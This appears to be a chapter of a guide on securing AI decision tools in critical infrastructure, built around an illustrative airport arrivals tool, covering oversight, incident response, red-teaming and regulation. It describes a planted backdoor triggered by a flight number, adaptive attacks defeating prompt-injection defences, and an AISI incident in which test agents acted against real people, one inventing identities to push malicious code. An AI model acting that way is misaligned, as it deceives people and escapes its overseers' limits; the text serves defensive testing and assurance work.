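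CISA and its partners advise operators to ask for AI systems that explain their decisions, but say it is an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for operational technology (OT). In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), people supervised drones that explained their own actions. Online participants understood 62.5% of the situation when the drones acted correctly, but only 23% when they made a wrong decision. Five domain experts also accepted a drone's false report that a person was in view. The researchers concluded that explanations made automation bias worse, although these percentages don't show how people would have done without explanations. An attacker who controls the AI's output may also control its explanations. CISA and its partners also recommend training staff to check the AI against other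 evidence, such as vibration, voltage or what they can see and hear, which is probably more useful than relying on explanations.

### Taking over late

People can also notice a failure but respond too slowly. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students controlled simulated air traffic. The automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths for half of the students, and resolved conflicts by itself for the other half. In both groups, it missed six of the 30 conflicts.

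The students whose automation resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer than the other group to deal with the conflicts it missed, though the two groups resolved a similar share of them. Students were less likely to resolve a missed conflict when their workload was above their own average, so an attacker would have good reason to wait for a busy hour. Fatigue had a similar effect in the combined results, but a separate analysis found no such effect among the students whose automation resolved conflicts.

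Professional controllers would probably be faster than students. But the students knew that the automation often failed, and a controller whose tool is wrong once in 10,000 recommendations has much less reason to stay alert.

The arrivals tool's override allows the controller 20 seconds to read an instruction and radio the pilot. If the controller needed 12 seconds more, aircraft closing at one nautical mile a minute would get 0.2 miles closer in that time, so the override would have to fire at 3.87 miles instead of 3.67. The airport should time its own controllers before it settles on either figure.

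### What real oversight requires

Five conditions make the difference between a reviewer who can stop an attack and one who only appears to be in charge:

| Condition | What an attacker can do if it is missing | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Cause harm before anyone can respond | Time staff in a drill and compare the result with the time until harm |
| An independent source of information | Deceive the AI and the reviewer with the same false data | Trace everything on the reviewer's screen back to its instruments |
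| Power to refuse | Count on staff to follow advice they doubt | Ask who has refused advice recently, and what happened to them |
| Practised manual skill | Disable the AI and wait for staff to make mistakes | Have staff run the process by hand at realistic load |
| A tolerable alarm load | Raise false alarms until staff ignore or silence them | Count alarms per person per hour, and how many are real |

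Reviewers need enough time to check each recommendation. The arrivals tool makes one every 18 seconds, or 200 an hour. If a proper check takes 25 seconds, one controller can check 144 an hour and at best glance at the other 56. The airport could share the work between two controllers, or have the tool make fewer recommendations. Some processes are too fast for any reviewer, and naming a supervisor who could never intervene in time would be misleading. For tasks such as balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) suggest full automation in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, provided that the system's design and safeguards keep it safe.

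**Independent information.** *Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 30 Airbus pilots flew a simulator while an attacker falsified the guidance that leads an aircraft down to the runway. Twenty-six pilots broke off the first approach, on average just over a minute before they would have landed. The other four landed because they had a good view of the runway. Several pilots said the attack would be harder to handle in bad weather, which would block that view.

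**Power to refuse.** A controller may have a "reject" button but feel unable to use it, for instance because managers compare landings per hour and each rejection loses a landing slot. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to have authority as well as competence and training. Controllers' authority should include switching off the arrivals tool without first having to prove that anything is wrong.

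*Flight rules for clinical AI* describes a vicious circle in which automation erodes skill and so increases the need for automation. It cites Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013. The pilots were flying a visual approach, had unintentionally turned off the automatic speed control, and didn't notice in time that the aircraft was too slow. At the airport with the arrivals tool, controllers can practise spacing aircraft by hand during quiet hours without reducing the number of landings. They also need to practise handling peak traffic in a simulator, since an attacker is unlikely to strike during a quiet hour.

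**Alarm load.** Smith and colleagues also gave the 30 pilots repeated false collision warnings. Twenty-six turned down the alert level, on average after four or five false instructions to manoeuvre, and 11 of those eventually put the system on standby, which stops its warnings. In another test, a false terrain warning made 20 pilots abandon their first landing. When it sounded again on the next approach, 11 of the 20 switched the warning system off.

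The study used a desktop simulator with one pilot at a time, and the pilots knew it was about cyberattacks, so crews in service might respond differently. But silencing an alarm that keeps sounding for no reason is understandable, and it leaves the aircraft without one of its last defences. Giving staff a middle setting helps. Most of the pilots who turned down the collision system kept its traffic alerts and lost only its instructions, which the researchers considered a fair balance.

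### How long plants can run by hand

The best recent figures on manual operation come from the SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training and surveys industrial security every year. For its 2026 survey, SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could keep up safe production in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Only 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, cited the 15% figure on 17 November when it urged policymakers to make resilience a priority (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

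The question was about losing the whole central control system. A plant that loses only an AI adviser should cope better, unless staff can't tell how far the intruder has got and have to disconnect central control too. The answers are also self-assessments, and Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, points out that seven security vendors sponsored the survey. Earlier results looked better. In the 2023 SANS survey, 56% of organisations reported a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity. Both results could be accurate, since a plant can have such a plan and still be unable to run that way for two days.

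Many outages last much longer than 48 hours. Hinton reports that 31% of ransomware incidents in the 2026 survey put a facility or system out of action for eight to 30 days, and another 11% for one to three months. A plant therefore needs enough trained people to cover weeks of shifts. In the same survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk.

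Senior security executives were more confident in a separate SANS survey. All of them expected production to continue if an attacker fully compromised the company's office IT, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. The two surveys asked different questions, and SANS didn't say how many executives answered. Only 58% of the executives' programmes required plant managers and frontline operators to attend drills, while 83% required office IT security staff to attend. Many executives may therefore never have seen the people who would run the manual controls test them.

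### Responding to a suspected attack

CISA and its partners want incident plans to cover attacks on AI systems and to explain how to bypass or replace the AI. A workable procedure has eight steps:

1. **Notice.** Set triggers in advance, such as three overrides in an hour or any advice that contradicts radar, so that nobody has to prove an attack before acting. Staff can't be the only detectors, since human operators noticed just 20% of the incidents in the SANS survey.
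2. **Isolate the AI.** Disconnect it from the network and remove its advice from the screens. Leave the computer on if that is safe, because switching it off erases evidence in its memory.
3. **Move to the fallback.** If the AI issues commands, do this at the same moment as step 2, so that the process is never without a controller.
4. **Preserve the model and input logs.** Copy the model, its settings and the logs before anyone repairs or reinstalls anything.
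5. **Establish what the attacker compromised.** It could be the data, the model or the network, and each needs a different repair.
6. **Restore a known good version.** Use a copy from before the compromise, stored where the attacker could not have reached it. Restoring the model achieves nothing if the fault was in its inputs.
7. **Report.** Tell the authorities, the supplier and other operators that use the same product. Legal deadlines may require a first report long before the investigation ends.
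8. **Return to service.** Run the AI without showing its advice and compare that advice with what staff do. Then bring it back in quiet hours, and at peak times last.

Steps 5 to 8 can take a long time. Hoffman, writing for SANS, notes that organisations in its 2025 survey detected nearly half of incidents within 24 hours but took more than a month to remediate almost 20% of them. Managers will want to skip step 4 to get the AI running again, but reinstalling the software may destroy the only evidence of how the attacker got in.

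### Why an attack on a model is hard to confirm

An ordinary intrusion often leaves traces that are hard to explain innocently, such as a program that nobody installed or a login from an employee who was asleep. An attack through a model's inputs may leave no such traces, because the data arrive through the usual channel, the software is unchanged, and the bad output looks like one of the model's ordinary mistakes.

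Suppose, as before, that one in 10,000 of the arrivals tool's recommendations is dangerous by accident. The tool makes 800 recommendations in a four-hour evening, so a dangerous one will turn up about every 13 evenings on average without any attack. If the errors were independent, three or more would occur in one evening only about once in 12,000 evenings, or more than 30 years. But a storm unlike any in the training data could cause three in an hour. Three are a good reason to isolate the tool, but they don't prove an attack.

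Investigators can narrow down the cause by replaying the event. They feed the logged inputs to a trusted copy of the same version on a separate computer and compare the results:

| Finding | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The installed model's hash differs from the one the supplier signed | Someone changed the model after delivery |
| The logged inputs disagree with independent records | A spoofed signal, a faulty sensor or altered data |
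| The inputs were true and the trusted copy gives a safe answer, but the tool gave a dangerous one | An intruder or a fault on the tool's computer |
| The tool gave a safe answer, but the screen showed a dangerous one | Someone altered the message on its way to the screen |
| The inputs were true and the trusted copy gives the same dangerous answer | An ordinary error, poisoned training data or a backdoor |

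The case in the last row is the hardest to resolve, because an accidental error and a planted one look the same. CISA and its partners warn that when a model's decisions are hard to understand, its errors are hard to diagnose and recovery takes longer.

Replay works only if the logs are complete. CISA and its partners recommend recording the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps. Investigators also need the model version, its settings, what appeared on the screen and what the person did. The logs should leave the AI's computer through a one-way link, so that an intruder there can't edit them. For illustration, if the arrivals tool makes 200 recommendations an hour for 16 hours a day, and each takes 50 kilobytes to record, the logs come to about 58 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Language models are harder to replay because developers usually build in some randomness,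 so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. A supplier that hosts the model in the cloud may also have replaced it by the time an investigation starts.

### A busy evening with the arrivals tool

The airport runs this exercise in a simulator, with the controllers, engineers and managers who would respond to a real attack. They know only that traffic is heavy and the wind is from the north. The organisers have planted a backdoor in the simulated tool. When Flight 417 approaches in a north wind, the tool recommends a speed 30 knots too high for the aircraft behind it. All the figures are illustrative.

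| Time | Event | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 18:40 | The controller accepts the bad speed. The override fires and the aircraft behind Flight 417 leaves the queue | |
| 18:44 | The next aircraft moves up behind Flight 417 and the tool repeats its advice. The controller checks radar and refuses | Notice |
| 18:45 | The supervisor withdraws the tool's advice, and an engineer disconnects it but leaves it on. Controllers start spacing aircraft by hand | Isolate, fall back |
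| 18:46 | New arrivals circle for six minutes while controllers widen the gaps that the tool had set | Fall back |
| 18:55 | The engineer copies the model, settings and logs | Preserve |
| 19:30 | The hash matches, the inputs were true, and a trusted copy gives the same bad speed | Establish the cause |
| 19:50 | Investigators change one input at a time. With a different flight number, the speed becomes safe | Establish the cause |

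A flight number should not affect what speed is safe. The result could be an accident of the training data, but it is suspicious enough to treat as a backdoor.

The supervisor must decide whether to ask for flights to be delayed well before anyone knows this, and that decision is the most urgent. Forty aircraft an hour are arriving, and controllers can land only 34 without the tool. The six-minute pause leaves four aircraft waiting, and the number then grows by six an hour. If arriving aircraft have enough spare fuel to wait 20 minutes, the airport can hold about 11, a limit it will reach at about 20:05. Delays must therefore begin by 19:05 for flights still on the ground an hour away, so the supervisor has 20 minutes from withdrawing the tool to ask for them and can't wait for the engineers' findings.

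Restoring the tool is also harder than the plan assumed. The backdoored model has a valid signature because the supplier's own engineer built it. The previous version gives a safe speed behind Flight 417, but it came from the same team and could have a different trigger. The airport has no version it knows is good, so it must work without the tool until a second team has checked the data and retrained the model, which could take weeks.

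The exercise also exposes a mistake in the plan's contact list. Staff are supposed to call the supplier's support line, but the disgruntled engineer works on the team that answers it. The airport needs a separate contact in the supplier's security office and its own way to warn other airports that use the tool.

For the next exercise, the organisers could remove the most experienced controller and replace the backdoor with an ordinary storm. If every exercise involves an attack, staff will learn to expect one and may stop looking for simpler causes.

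## Testing the system as an attacker would

The airport's exercise tested how staff would respond to a backdoor the organisers had planted. To find weaknesses that nobody planted, an operator needs people who will try to defeat the whole system, including the network, the sensor checks, the override and the staff. They can't safely do this at an airport full of passengers, so most of the testing has to happen elsewhere, in increasingly realistic stages.

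### From desk review to limited service

CISA and its partners advise operators to start on infrastructure built for testing, where crude tests allow quick changes. Operators then move to realistic systems outside production, and test in production only when those results are good enough. The sequence below follows that order in more detail:

| Stage | What it can reveal | What permits the next stage |
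|---|---|---|
| **Desk review:** engineers compare the design with the threat model | Missing safeguards, forbidden connections, dangerous commands that depend on one input | Every dangerous command has a safeguard, and every safeguard has a planned test |
| **Simulation:** the AI runs a software copy of the process | Unsafe advice, and small errors that build up | The process stays within its limits even with false inputs, and the simulator matches records of real operation |
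| **Hardware in the loop:** real controllers and monitors run a simulated process | Delays and faults in real devices | The override acts in time at the longest delay measured |
| **Replica network:** a copy of the site's computers, accounts and connections | Routes an intruder could take, and whether staff notice | Skilled attackers can't cause the physical harm, or can no longer do so after repairs |
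| **Shadow operation:** the AI reads live data, but nobody sees its advice | Errors and false alarms on real data | The error rate stays within its limit through busy hours and bad weather |
| **Limited service:** staff use the AI in quiet hours or in one district | How people use the advice, and how the process responds | Each increase in hours or authority has its own evidence |

Shadow operation can miss errors that simulation would catch, even though it looks more realistic. While the arrivals tool runs in shadow operation, aircraft follow the air traffic controllers' instructions. If the tool recommends a bad speed, the gap between aircraft doesn't shrink, and the tool's next recommendation starts from the controllers' safer spacing. Its mistakes therefore can't build up as they would in service. Shadow operation also reveals little about attacks, because nobody may falsify a live feed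 for a test. But engineers can record the feed and replay it in the simulator with false values added.

After a change to the system, testing restarts at the earliest stage the change could affect. That stage is usually simulation for a retrained model and may be the replica network for a new firewall rule.

### Why passing random tests is weak evidence

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases, and testers draw n cases at random. The chance that they see no failure is

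(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. If n trials produce no failures, the testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion cases takes about 3 billion trials without a failure. At 3,200 recommendations a day, the arrivals tool would need more than 2,500 years to complete them. A simulator running 1,000 times faster would still need about two and a half years, and the trials would have to start again after any change to the model.

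A failure at NATS, the company that runs most UK air traffic control, shows that a long record without failures can prove little. NATS (2023) describes a subsystem that had processed more than 15 million flight plans since October 2018 without losing both its primary and its backup. By the 3/n rule, that record supports a double failure rate below about one in 5 million plans. At that level of traffic, a rate near this limit would still mean a double failure about every year and a half.

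In August 2023, the subsystem received a valid plan that included two places with the same name, some 4,000 nautical miles apart. The software picked the wrong one, couldn't work out the UK part of the route, and stopped. The backup applied the same logic to the same plan and stopped too, less than 20 seconds after the plan arrived. Airlines probably cancelled more than 1,500 flights that day. NATS ruled out an attack, but anyone who knew about the flaw could have caused the same failure with one such plan.

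A different NATS system failed on 8 September 2026. *NATS report reveals one-millisecond software defect behind September air traffic chaos* (Harding, 2026) reports that a highly specific sequence of events exposed a defect during a window of about one millisecond. According to NATS (2026), the failure delayed, cancelled or diverted more than 2,000 flights. If, for illustration, the timing of an event varies at random over a minute, a test will hit a one-millisecond window about once in 60,000 tries, but an attacker who can control the timing can aim for it.

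Random tests are poor evidence about attacks, mainly because an attacker can look for rare failures and trigger them deliberately. Suppose one input in 10 billion makes the arrivals tool give a dangerous speed. Three billion random trials would have a 74% chance of missing it, and in ordinary use it would turn up about once in 8,600 years. An attacker who found that input and could recreate it would cause the failure every time.

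### Designing a red-team test

In a red-team test, skilled people try to defeat the system as an attacker would. Their findings depend heavily on the terms the operator sets. If the supplier refuses to give testers access to its update server, for example, the test doesn't cover an attack by a disgruntled engineer through that server. The operator should record that gap and look for other evidence to fill it.

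Testers usually have weeks, whereas a state-sponsored group may have months or years. The operator can make up some of the difference by giving testers the design documents, a copy of the model and an ordinary user's account. If a team has four weeks and would spend three of them getting into the office network, an office account gives it four weeks instead of one to test the rest of the system. For the arrivals tool, the team should attack separately from each starting point in the threat model, including the office network and a simulated radio transmitter.

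*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing learned models, states that there is no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. That is too strict for a plant, where testers who start with little knowledge can show how soon staff notice an intruder who is still finding their way around. But whether the system passes should depend on the attempts by testers who know how it works.

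Testers should aim for a physical outcome, such as bringing two simulated aircraft within three miles of each other or emptying a simulated tank. A team told to take over the server may stop once it succeeds, without testing whether the override would still work. If it fails, it may give up, even though forging a few position broadcasts would have done more harm.

The budget affects what a clean result is worth, since finding nothing in five days is much weaker evidence than finding nothing in fifty. One way to measure a team's thoroughness is to hide some known weaknesses in the replica. Suppose the organisers hide ten, and the team finds six of them along with nine real ones. If the team found the same share of both, there are about

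9 / 0.6 = 15

real weaknesses, of which six are still undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because real weaknesses tend to be harder to find than ones that somebody invented for a test.

The testers should also be independent of the developer, and of any manager whose launch date depends on the result. Developers tend to try the attacks they had in mind when they designed the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that outside researchers got past all 13 of the published defences for learned models that they examined, even though the developers had tried to test each defence against attacks adapted to it. The researchers picked these defences as instructive examples, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general, but it strongly supports having a separate team do the testing.

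After a repair, the same team should try variations of its attack, because a repair often blocks only the version the team reported. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is completely specified. By that definition, any change to the defence calls for a new attack.

### Defences that failed against adaptive testers

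A fixed test can greatly understate how often attacks succeed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations used automated search and human testers to attack 12 prompt-injection defences. Against most of them, the success rate rose from near zero in fixed tests to over 90%. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google also let attackers improve their attacks against a running defence when it tested its Gemini models.

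An adaptive attacker can look harmless if the test ends too soon. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an AI attacker sees how its target responds and changes its approach. Attacks succeeded in the first turn 0–1% of the time, so these targets would have scored almost perfectly on a one-turn test, even if later attacks succeeded.

All these tests involved models and their filters, without the limited permissions and overrides that a plant should have. The testers could also make many attempts, whereas an intruder at a plant may be caught after a few. But an attacker who can buy the same product can practise on it in private for as long as necessary and make only the final attempt at the plant.

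### Testbeds and digital twins

An operator that can't afford its own replica may be able to use a shared one. *A Roadmap to Available ICS Datasets and Testbeds for Cybersecurity Research* (Alqahtani and Hammoudeh, 2026) reviews the public options for industrial control systems. Recorded datasets are useful for comparing attack detectors, but only testbeds can react to an attacker. Some testbeds exist only in software, while others use real industrial equipment, such as a laboratory in New Orleans that imitates a gas pipeline, power distribution and wastewater treatment.

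Alqahtani and Hammoudeh found no standard datasets for benchmarking, and the existing datasets had too few modern attacks and too little traffic from real operations. They also found it difficult to validate security tools that use AI. The datasets they compare cover water, power, pipelines, railways, factories and buildings, but not aviation. The attacks are mostly conventional, such as flooding a network, replaying old messages or falsifying readings, and none is listed as an attack on a learned model. A supplier can therefore do well on public data without having tested its system against threats specific to AI.

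The right kind of replica depends on what the operator wants to know. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) describes a testbed for studying how intruders move through a company's network. It uses a digital twin, a software copy of the physical process, because a twin is cheaper and safer. The paper recommends real devices and a real process for spotting anomalies in operating data.

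*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes an ambitious example from aviation, a twin of the airspace managed by London's area control centre, built for training and testing AI air traffic controllers. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), Keane, Pepper and colleagues set out the evidence needed to show that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses, but they do not yet claim that it is. Their framework currently leaves out security. The twin also simplifies the lower airspace used by flights arriving at and leaving London's airports, where a tool like the arrivals tool would work.

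The project has also planned a form of shadow operation. Aerospace America reported that a 2026 experiment would feed an AI agent real-time information about aircraft. In January, Keane and colleagues were still developing the twin's ability to receive live data through a one-way connection.

### Security testing by AI

AI has made some kinds of attack testing much faster. In summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used Claude Sonnet 4 to reproduce attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. PNNL estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. When a tool the researchers had supplied failed, Claude switched to another known technique. Anthropic makes Claude, so it has an interest in the result. Claude Sonnet 4 is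 now well behind the best models.

PNNL (2026) describes a cycle in which defenders reconstruct a reported attack, run it against their defences and update them if necessary. The greatest benefit is probably in retesting, because an operator that could afford only one red-team test a year may now be able to repeat known attacks after every significant change.

AI can find unknown weaknesses too. When AISI had models test its own cloud systems, one model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data. The attack combined five steps, and finding it cost less than £150 in model usage. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

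AI agents that test systems need firm limits. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in July 2026 in which agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press for its approval. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters against misuse, but nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to conclude it couldn't solve the task within the rules.

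At a plant, a similar mistake could move real equipment, so AI testers should work on a replica with no route to the live site or the open internet. A monitor should watch for actions outside the agreed scope and be able to stop the test.

### Why the live system stays partly untested

Operators eventually have to rely on the real site behaving like the replica. Thapa and colleagues write that security researchers often assume conditions such as offline tests and models they can inspect. Operators, however, work with infrastructure that runs continuously, contains old equipment and components that only the supplier can examine, and allows few opportunities for testing. A plant that stops for two four-hour maintenance periods a year can be tested while shut down for less than 0.1% of the time. If testers attack the plant while it is running and succeed, they could cause the harm that the test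 is meant to prevent.

Staff can still run some checks on the live system. They can compare its software versions, accounts and firewall rules with the replica's, which could reveal a forgotten firewall exception, and they can disconnect the AI in a quiet hour to confirm that the fallback takes over. Neither check shows how the site would behave under attack at its busiest, so the operator should list what it has tested only on the replica.

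### When a good result is misleading

Several reassuring results have less reassuring explanations:

| Result | Possible explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| No attack succeeded | The attack software was faulty, or the task was impossible | Switch off the defence on the replica and see whether the same attacks work |
| Attacks designed for the defence did no better than ordinary ones | The testers didn't adapt them well | Give the defence to another team |
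| Each of three attacks beat only 10% of cases | Each beat a different 10%, so 30% are vulnerable | Count a case as a failure if any attack beats it |
| Staff found the intruders within an hour | They knew the date of the test | Tell only the people who must be able to stop it |
| The system passed every test in a standard set | The developer had tuned it to that set | Keep some tests secret until the end |

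*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* treats the second result as a warning sign, because an attack that accounts for a defence should almost always do much better than one that ignores it. The third check follows a recommendation in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* to score each case by the most successful attack against it.

### Pass and fail criteria for the arrivals tool

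The airport should write its criteria before testing starts, or a failure may come to look like bad luck. For the current tool, which only advises, they might be as follows (all figures are illustrative):

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors, over 100,000 recommendations in shadow operation | No more than four dangerous speeds | Five or more |
| False position broadcasts, in simulation | The tool reports every conflict with radar large enough to make its advice unsafe | It gives unsafe advice without a warning |
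| Harmful advice, with the real monitor and simulated aircraft | Every gap stays at three miles or more, even when radar data arrive late | Any gap falls below three miles |
| Red-team test on the replica, 40 working days from each starting point | No route to a gap below three miles or a silenced warning | Any route the team can repeat, even if it needs unusual weather |
| Loss of the tool at peak traffic, in a simulator | Controllers keep every gap at three miles or more, with no more than 11 aircraft waiting | Any smaller gap, or a twelfth aircraft waiting |
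| Needless overrides, in shadow operation | No more than one a day | More than one on any day |

The limit of four dangerous speeds comes from the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, extended to allow for some failures. If a tool produces four or fewer in 100,000 independent cases, we can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below one in 10,000. The supplier needs a tool with a much lower rate than that to be reasonably sure of passing. A tool with a true rate of exactly one in 10,000, as in the earlier examples, would average ten dangerous speeds per test and pass only about 3% of the time. One with a rate of one in 50,000 would pass about 95% of the time.

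For the harmful-advice test, engineers replace the model with a program that always gives the most dangerous advice the tool's limits allow. The simulated controllers accept that advice and respond to the override as slowly as the slowest controller the airport has timed. An override that passes this test should also protect against a backdoor in the model, so engineers don't have to guess the trigger.

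If the tool passes, the airport can begin using it in quiet hours, with rules for stopping set in advance. The airport would return the tool to shadow operation after three overrides in an hour, and to simulation after a dangerous speed that no test had predicted.

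## Getting approval and staying under supervision

Passing every test is evidence that the arrivals tool is safe enough to use only if the replica resembles the airport and the tests covered the dangerous cases. Someone outside the project has to judge whether both conditions are met. To do so, that person checks the reasoning in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe and secure for a stated use.

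### Building an assurance case

An assurance case starts with a claim, a statement that could turn out to be false. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and an honest case also lists the remaining doubts. Large claims usually break down into smaller, testable ones.

For the arrivals tool, one claim might be that an attacker who controls the tool's advice can't use it to bring two aircraft within three nautical miles of each other. The argument is that a separate monitor withdraws dangerous advice in time, whatever the model recommends. It holds only if all four of these smaller claims are true (the details are illustrative):

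| Claim | Evidence | Doubt left |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor measures the true gap | The radar data carry authentication and a time stamp, and the threshold allows for radar error | An attacker who steals the radar's key could forge its data |
| The override starts early enough | Every gap stayed at three miles or more in the simulator, even with the slowest controller's response time | Controllers may respond more slowly in a real emergency |
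| An attacker can't change the monitor | It runs on separate hardware with a physical key, and a red team found no way in after 40 days | A team with more time might find one, or staff might leave the key in the switch |
| Aircraft that leave the queue have somewhere safe to go | The tool stops giving advice when the reserved area is full or closed | A storm could close the area while aircraft are on their way to it |

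Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the four claims. If the doubts are independent, the reviewer's confidence in all four together should be

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

or 81%. If the doubts are related, it could be anywhere from 80% to 95%. These percentages express judgement and don't come from failure records, but they are a useful warning that several good pieces of evidence can add up to a weaker case than any one of them suggests.

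The airport can respond to a doubt by gathering more evidence, restricting how it uses the tool, or asking the approver to accept the risk. Restrictions become part of the operational domain, the stated conditions under which an AI system has been shown to work. For the arrivals tool, these conditions might be no more than 40 arrivals an hour, winds below 35 knots and an open reserved area. The case does not support using the tool outside them.

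An assurance case can also become paperwork for a decision already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that those who prepared the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They missed the design flaws that destroyed it. One remedy is to pay a separate team to look for reasons the main claim might be false, and to give the approver its objections alongside the case.

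### Aviation's existing security rules

Aircraft manufacturers already have to produce evidence that their aircraft are protected against attacks. They usually follow a standard called DO-326A in the United States and ED-202A in Europe. The manufacturer identifies attacks that could endanger the aircraft, adds safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable, and verifies that the safeguards work. EASA applies its guidance on this process, AMC 20-42, to aircraft systems that contain AI. EASA also suggests that the same principles could be used in other areas, such as air traffic control, until those areas have their own guidance.

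A second set of EU rules, Part-IS, covers organisations, because a secure design doesn't help much if anyone at a maintenance company can alter it. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), Part-IS requires airlines, maintenance organisations, air navigation service providers and others to run an information security management system. The rules took effect in two stages, on 16 October 2025 and 22 February 2026. An air traffic service that used the arrivals tool would also have to assess the risks from its suppliers, including who can change the model.

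In the United States, the FAA has mostly added security requirements one aircraft design at a time, through "special conditions" for features that the general rules don't adequately cover. According to GAO, the manufacturer assesses the risks and proposes a way to comply, and the FAA approves the test plans and reviews the results. If the design relies on the airline to limit a risk, the airline must run a network security programme for the aircraft.

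Assumptions can go unchecked when an aircraft passes from manufacturer to airline. According to minutes from RTCA (2025), the US body that publishes DO-326A, Boeing said it had not validated many of the assumptions about operators made during product development and was taking steps to correct this. In an assurance case, each unvalidated assumption would be a claim without evidence.

In August 2024 the FAA proposed to turn its special conditions into a general rule. An FAA official told the RTCA meeting in June 2025 that the rule was on track for publication in January 2026. But Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported on 1 June that the FAA was still issuing special conditions and had not sent a final rule to the White House budget office. GAO still described the rule as a proposal in July.

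### EASA's proposals for AI

Existing software standards assume that developers write requirements first and then write code to meet them, so a reviewer can trace one to the other. Werner (2026) explains in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that this doesn't work for a model that learns from data, so standards such as DO-178, the main one for aircraft software, are insufficient for AI.

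EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They cover AI trained on data that assists people (Level 1) or acts under their oversight (Level 2), according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, as Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to each area of aviation. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 sets of rules to amend, including Part-IS and those for air traffic management.

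The concept paper that extends EASA's guidance to Level 3, where AI may act with little or no human intervention, is at an earlier stage. EASA released it as a proposed third issue on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. Neither document is binding yet, but EASA has already applied its earlier concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, so a developer who ignores the guidance may face the same requirements anyway.

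The second issue has three information-security objectives. The developer should identify AI-specific security risks that affect safety, document how it will reduce them, and verify that the safeguards work. EASA suggests considering adversarial inputs, poisoning and "oracle" attacks, in which an attacker sends a model carefully chosen inputs and studies the outputs to prepare a more harmful attack. The arrivals tool's supplier would therefore have reason to limit how freely strangers can query a demonstration version.

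EASA acknowledges that no commonly recognised protection for AI has proved effective in all cases, and it expects an AI system's protection to weaken faster than that of conventional aviation technology. It therefore wants designers to make these systems fail safely and securely under unforeseen attacks. An independent override is one way to do this, but developers who add one still have to do the security work. EASA allows extra risk mitigation to make up for some gaps in the evidence about how a model learned or how well people can understand it, but not for gaps in the security assessment.

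### The FAA's approach

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* likewise requires that AI be shown to be safe before anyone uses it in aviation. In its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, the agency also acknowledges that traditional design assurance is not enough for these systems.

The two agencies differ mainly in the order of their work. EASA is writing a general set of AI requirements and will then adapt it to each area. The FAA prefers to work within its existing rules and introduce AI gradually, so its methods can develop with experience, according to Airways. It wants applicants to disclose any use of AI early and expects to be directly involved in AI projects because they are novel or unusual, Unmanned Airspace reported. EASA's method gives developers more requirements to design to, but may fix them before anyone knows which ones work. The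 FAA's method is more flexible, but developers may not learn what evidence the agency wants until a project is under way.

The FAA both operates and approves air traffic control systems on the ground. If a US airport used the arrivals tool, the FAA would probably authorise it under its own security handbook, which follows the US standards institute's risk framework. GAO found that this process covers all the key practices it looked for, but the FAA has had more trouble carrying it out and had fully met only three of seven objectives for protecting its networks. The FAA must also follow a policy that the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) issued in August on the department's own use of AI. GAO and Congress can examine such a system, but the FAA doesn't need their approval before using it.

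### The EU AI Act and related laws

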